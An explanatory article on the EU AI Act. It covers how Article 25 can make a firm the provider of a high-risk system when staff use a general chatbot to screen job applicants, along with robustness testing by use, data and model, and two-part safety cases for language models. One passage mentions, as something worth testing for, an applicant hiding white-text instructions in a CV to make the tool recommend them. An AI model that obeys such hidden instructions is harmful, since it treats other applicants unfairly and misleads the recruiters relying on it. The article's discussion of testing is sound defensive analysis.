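ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* gives the amended text for the listed uses. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* adds a later date, 2 August 2030, for high-risk systems intended for public authorities.

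The EU's main reason for the delay was that the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Without standards, providers had to work out for themselves what "robust enough" meant for their systems, which made compliance more expensive than legislators had expected.

### From a general chatbot to job applicants

Suppose a company sells a chatbot for general office work, and its terms forbid using it in recruitment. A logistics firm buys access, and its staff use the chatbot to write emails and summarise reports. The firm is a *deployer*, an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, and the chatbot is not high-risk. Then a recruiter at the firm pastes in 400 applications for ten jobs and asks for the best 30.

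The software has not changed, but selecting job applicants is one of the high-risk uses listed in the Act. The European Commission's *Article 25*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, states that anyone who changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk becomes its provider. From 2 December 2027, the logistics firm could therefore have to meet the requirements for a high-risk system, including the conformity assessment, because one recruiter used the software to select applicants.

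CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* discusses a similar case, in which Microsoft forbids the use of its Copilot assistant to filter job applications and someone at another company does so anyway. Scannell, of the law firm William Fry, calls the rule a potential "massive time bomb", because companies might become providers of high-risk systems without realising it. It isn't obvious that one employee's unauthorised experiment changes the system's purpose for the whole firm. The case would be much clearer if managers knew about the practice and let it continue.

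Responsibility could also end up with other companies, depending on what each of them does.

| What happens | Probable provider of the high-risk system |
|---|---|
| The logistics firm selects applicants with the chatbot, against the terms | The logistics firm |
| The chatbot's maker advertises it for selecting applicants | The chatbot's maker |
| A software company builds a recruitment tool on the model and sells it to the logistics firm | The software company |
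| The logistics firm puts its own name on that recruitment tool | The logistics firm |

When responsibility passes to the logistics firm, the chatbot's maker is normally no longer the provider of that system, but it still has to help the firm comply. The Omnibus describes this help in more detail than the original Act. The help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. The firm would need all of these because it doesn't know what data the model learned from or how often it misreads a CV.

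The maker doesn't have to provide this help if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Here the maker had forbidden recruitment, so the logistics firm would probably have the duties without the information it needs to fulfil them. The exception is fair to a maker that didn't want its system used for recruitment. It also gives every maker a reason to forbid high-risk uses in its terms, even if it knows many customers will ignore them. The firm's practical choices would be to stop the recruiter from using the system this way or to buy a tool whose provider designed and tested it for recruitment.

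If the logistics firm buys such a tool, the software company has to make a written agreement with the supplier of the underlying model about the information, access and help it needs. The logistics firm becomes a deployer again, and deployers of high-risk systems have lighter duties than providers.

### Robustness by use, data and model

The provider of the recruitment tool has to show that the tool is robust, but the Act doesn't say how. Tamponi and colleagues argue that no general answer is possible, because robustness is not a fixed property of a system. A tester has to decide which aspect of performance should stay stable (robustness *of what*) and which changes it has to withstand (robustness *to what*).

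The answer to the first question depends on which mistakes matter most. A video filter for children should exclude some harmless videos rather than let a harmful one through. A shop that uses cameras to detect shoplifters may accept false alarms if the system catches most thieves. The two systems could have the same overall accuracy, but a test of the filter should focus on the harmful videos it lets through, and a test of the shop's system should focus on the thieves it misses.

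Tamponi and colleagues base their answer to the second question on the use, the data and the model. The use determines which changes in the surroundings can cause problems, such as a new type of hospital scanner. The type of data determines what form these changes take, so testers might blur an image but add spelling mistakes to a text. The model matters because different designs have different weaknesses. For example, a common training technique called batch normalisation improves accuracy but makes some models more vulnerable to inputs altered to cause errors.

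Tamponi and colleagues compare two studies of neural networks that detect disease in medical images. In one, researchers attacked a network that checks tissue slides for kidney cancer, using images they had altered to cause mistakes. In the other, researchers trained a network to detect signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays from a Chinese hospital, then tested it on American X-rays. Tamponi and colleagues conclude that similar systems can need very different tests.

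Researchers chose different tests for the two networks, but that doesn't mean each network needed only the test it received. The kidney network also faced a change of location, since it was trained on slides from an American collection and tested on slides from Aachen, Germany. Someone could also tamper with a chest X-ray. A hospital that bought either network would probably want both tests.

The distinction is still useful for the recruitment tool. Suppose it scores applicants out of 100 and selects those with at least 80 for interview, and reformatting a CV changes its score by no more than 2 points. If 40 of the 400 applicants score between 78 and 82, even this small change could decide whether each of them gets an interview. The tester should therefore measure changes in who is selected as well as changes in the scores.

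Testers can base tests on the tool's use, its data and its model. Because the tool affects people's careers, testers should check whether changing only an applicant's name changes the result. Applicants write their own CVs, so an applicant might hide an instruction in white letters telling the tool to recommend them. And because the tool contains a language model, a small change in the wording of the recruiter's request might alter the selection.

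Tamponi and colleagues say that EU standards don't yet give this kind of guidance. The existing international series on robustness covers neural networks in general terms and largely leaves out general-purpose models. Tamponi and colleagues propose keeping the general standards for shared principles and adding standards for each field that list the changes a system in that field should withstand. Providers could suggest new tests for a shared collection that the standards bodies would maintain.

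This would help the makers of recruitment tools more than makers of general chatbots, because a tester can't choose suitable changes for a chatbot until someone has decided what it will be used for. The proposed lists should, in principle, be exhaustive for each field, but Tamponi and colleagues admit that nobody can identify every risk, so the lists would have the same limit as the catalogue of computer-vision risks.

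### A safety case for the model or for each use

A safety case holds only for its stated context, so a single case for every possible use of a language model would have to cover contexts that nobody has listed. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* gives several reasons why the usual methods don't fit such models. Developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training. The model's behaviour also depends on its instructions, the documents it can search and the tools it can use, so changing any of these may affect the risk.

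The paper reviews 112 studies and finds that safety cases for AI most often make conditional claims, supported by tests. Even its example of an "absolute" claim is limited to summarising documents in approved companies. Another example is the claim that a system is safe when authorised employees use it with text from internal sources. Evidence about the model alone can't establish claims like these, because they are about a particular use.

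Some claims apply to many uses at once. A developer might test whether a model can help someone carry out a serious cyberattack and conclude that it can't. If that conclusion is correct, it holds whether the customer is a bank or a school, and neither has to repeat the tests. Such *inability* arguments are best suited to a safety case about the model itself.

A claim that a model can't do something dangerous still depends on conditions. A model that can't carry out an attack from a chat window may be able to do so after a customer retrains it or connects it to hacking tools. The developer therefore has to state which tools and modifications its tests covered. A claim that the model *won't* do something is less secure than a claim that it can't, because the right prompt may get the model to do it. If a later version gains the dangerous ability, the developer needs a different argument, perhaps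 based on filters or restricted access.

A developer could also argue that a new model is at least as safe as an earlier version on a set of misuse tests. The paper warns that safety cases often make such comparisons without establishing whether the older system was safe enough. A comparison can also omit the uses that matter to a particular customer. The new model might refuse more dangerous requests than the old one and still be worse at judging applicants whose first language isn't English.

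The most workable arrangement is probably a safety case in two parts. The developer would write the part about the model, covering dangerous abilities, resistance to manipulation and known failures. The provider of each product would write the part about its use. For the recruitment tool, this would cover the selection tests, the jobs and languages involved, and the recruiters who check the results. The provider could rely on the developer's evidence about cyberattacks, but would need its own evidence about fairness to applicants.

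The paper proposes reusable templates for claims, arguments and evidence, and the provider of the recruitment tool could write one case for a thousand employers. Each employer would then check the conditions that differ locally, much as hospitals had to validate the sepsis alarm on their own patients. A small employer, like a small hospital, would have too little data to do this well, because ten vacancies a year are too few to reveal a modest bias.

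The law only partly supports this arrangement. When Article 25 requires the original provider to hand over documentation and information about known failures, the new provider gets much of what the first part should contain. But if the original provider has ruled out high-risk uses, the new provider may have to write the second part without the first.

Updates to a language model can invalidate earlier tests, as they can for driverless cars, and the model's developer can make them without the customer's consent or knowledge. The provider of the recruitment tool can ask the developer to keep the old version available, or repeat its most important tests after each update. Few safety cases cover this, and at most a tenth of the reviewed studies connected their claims to monitoring during use.
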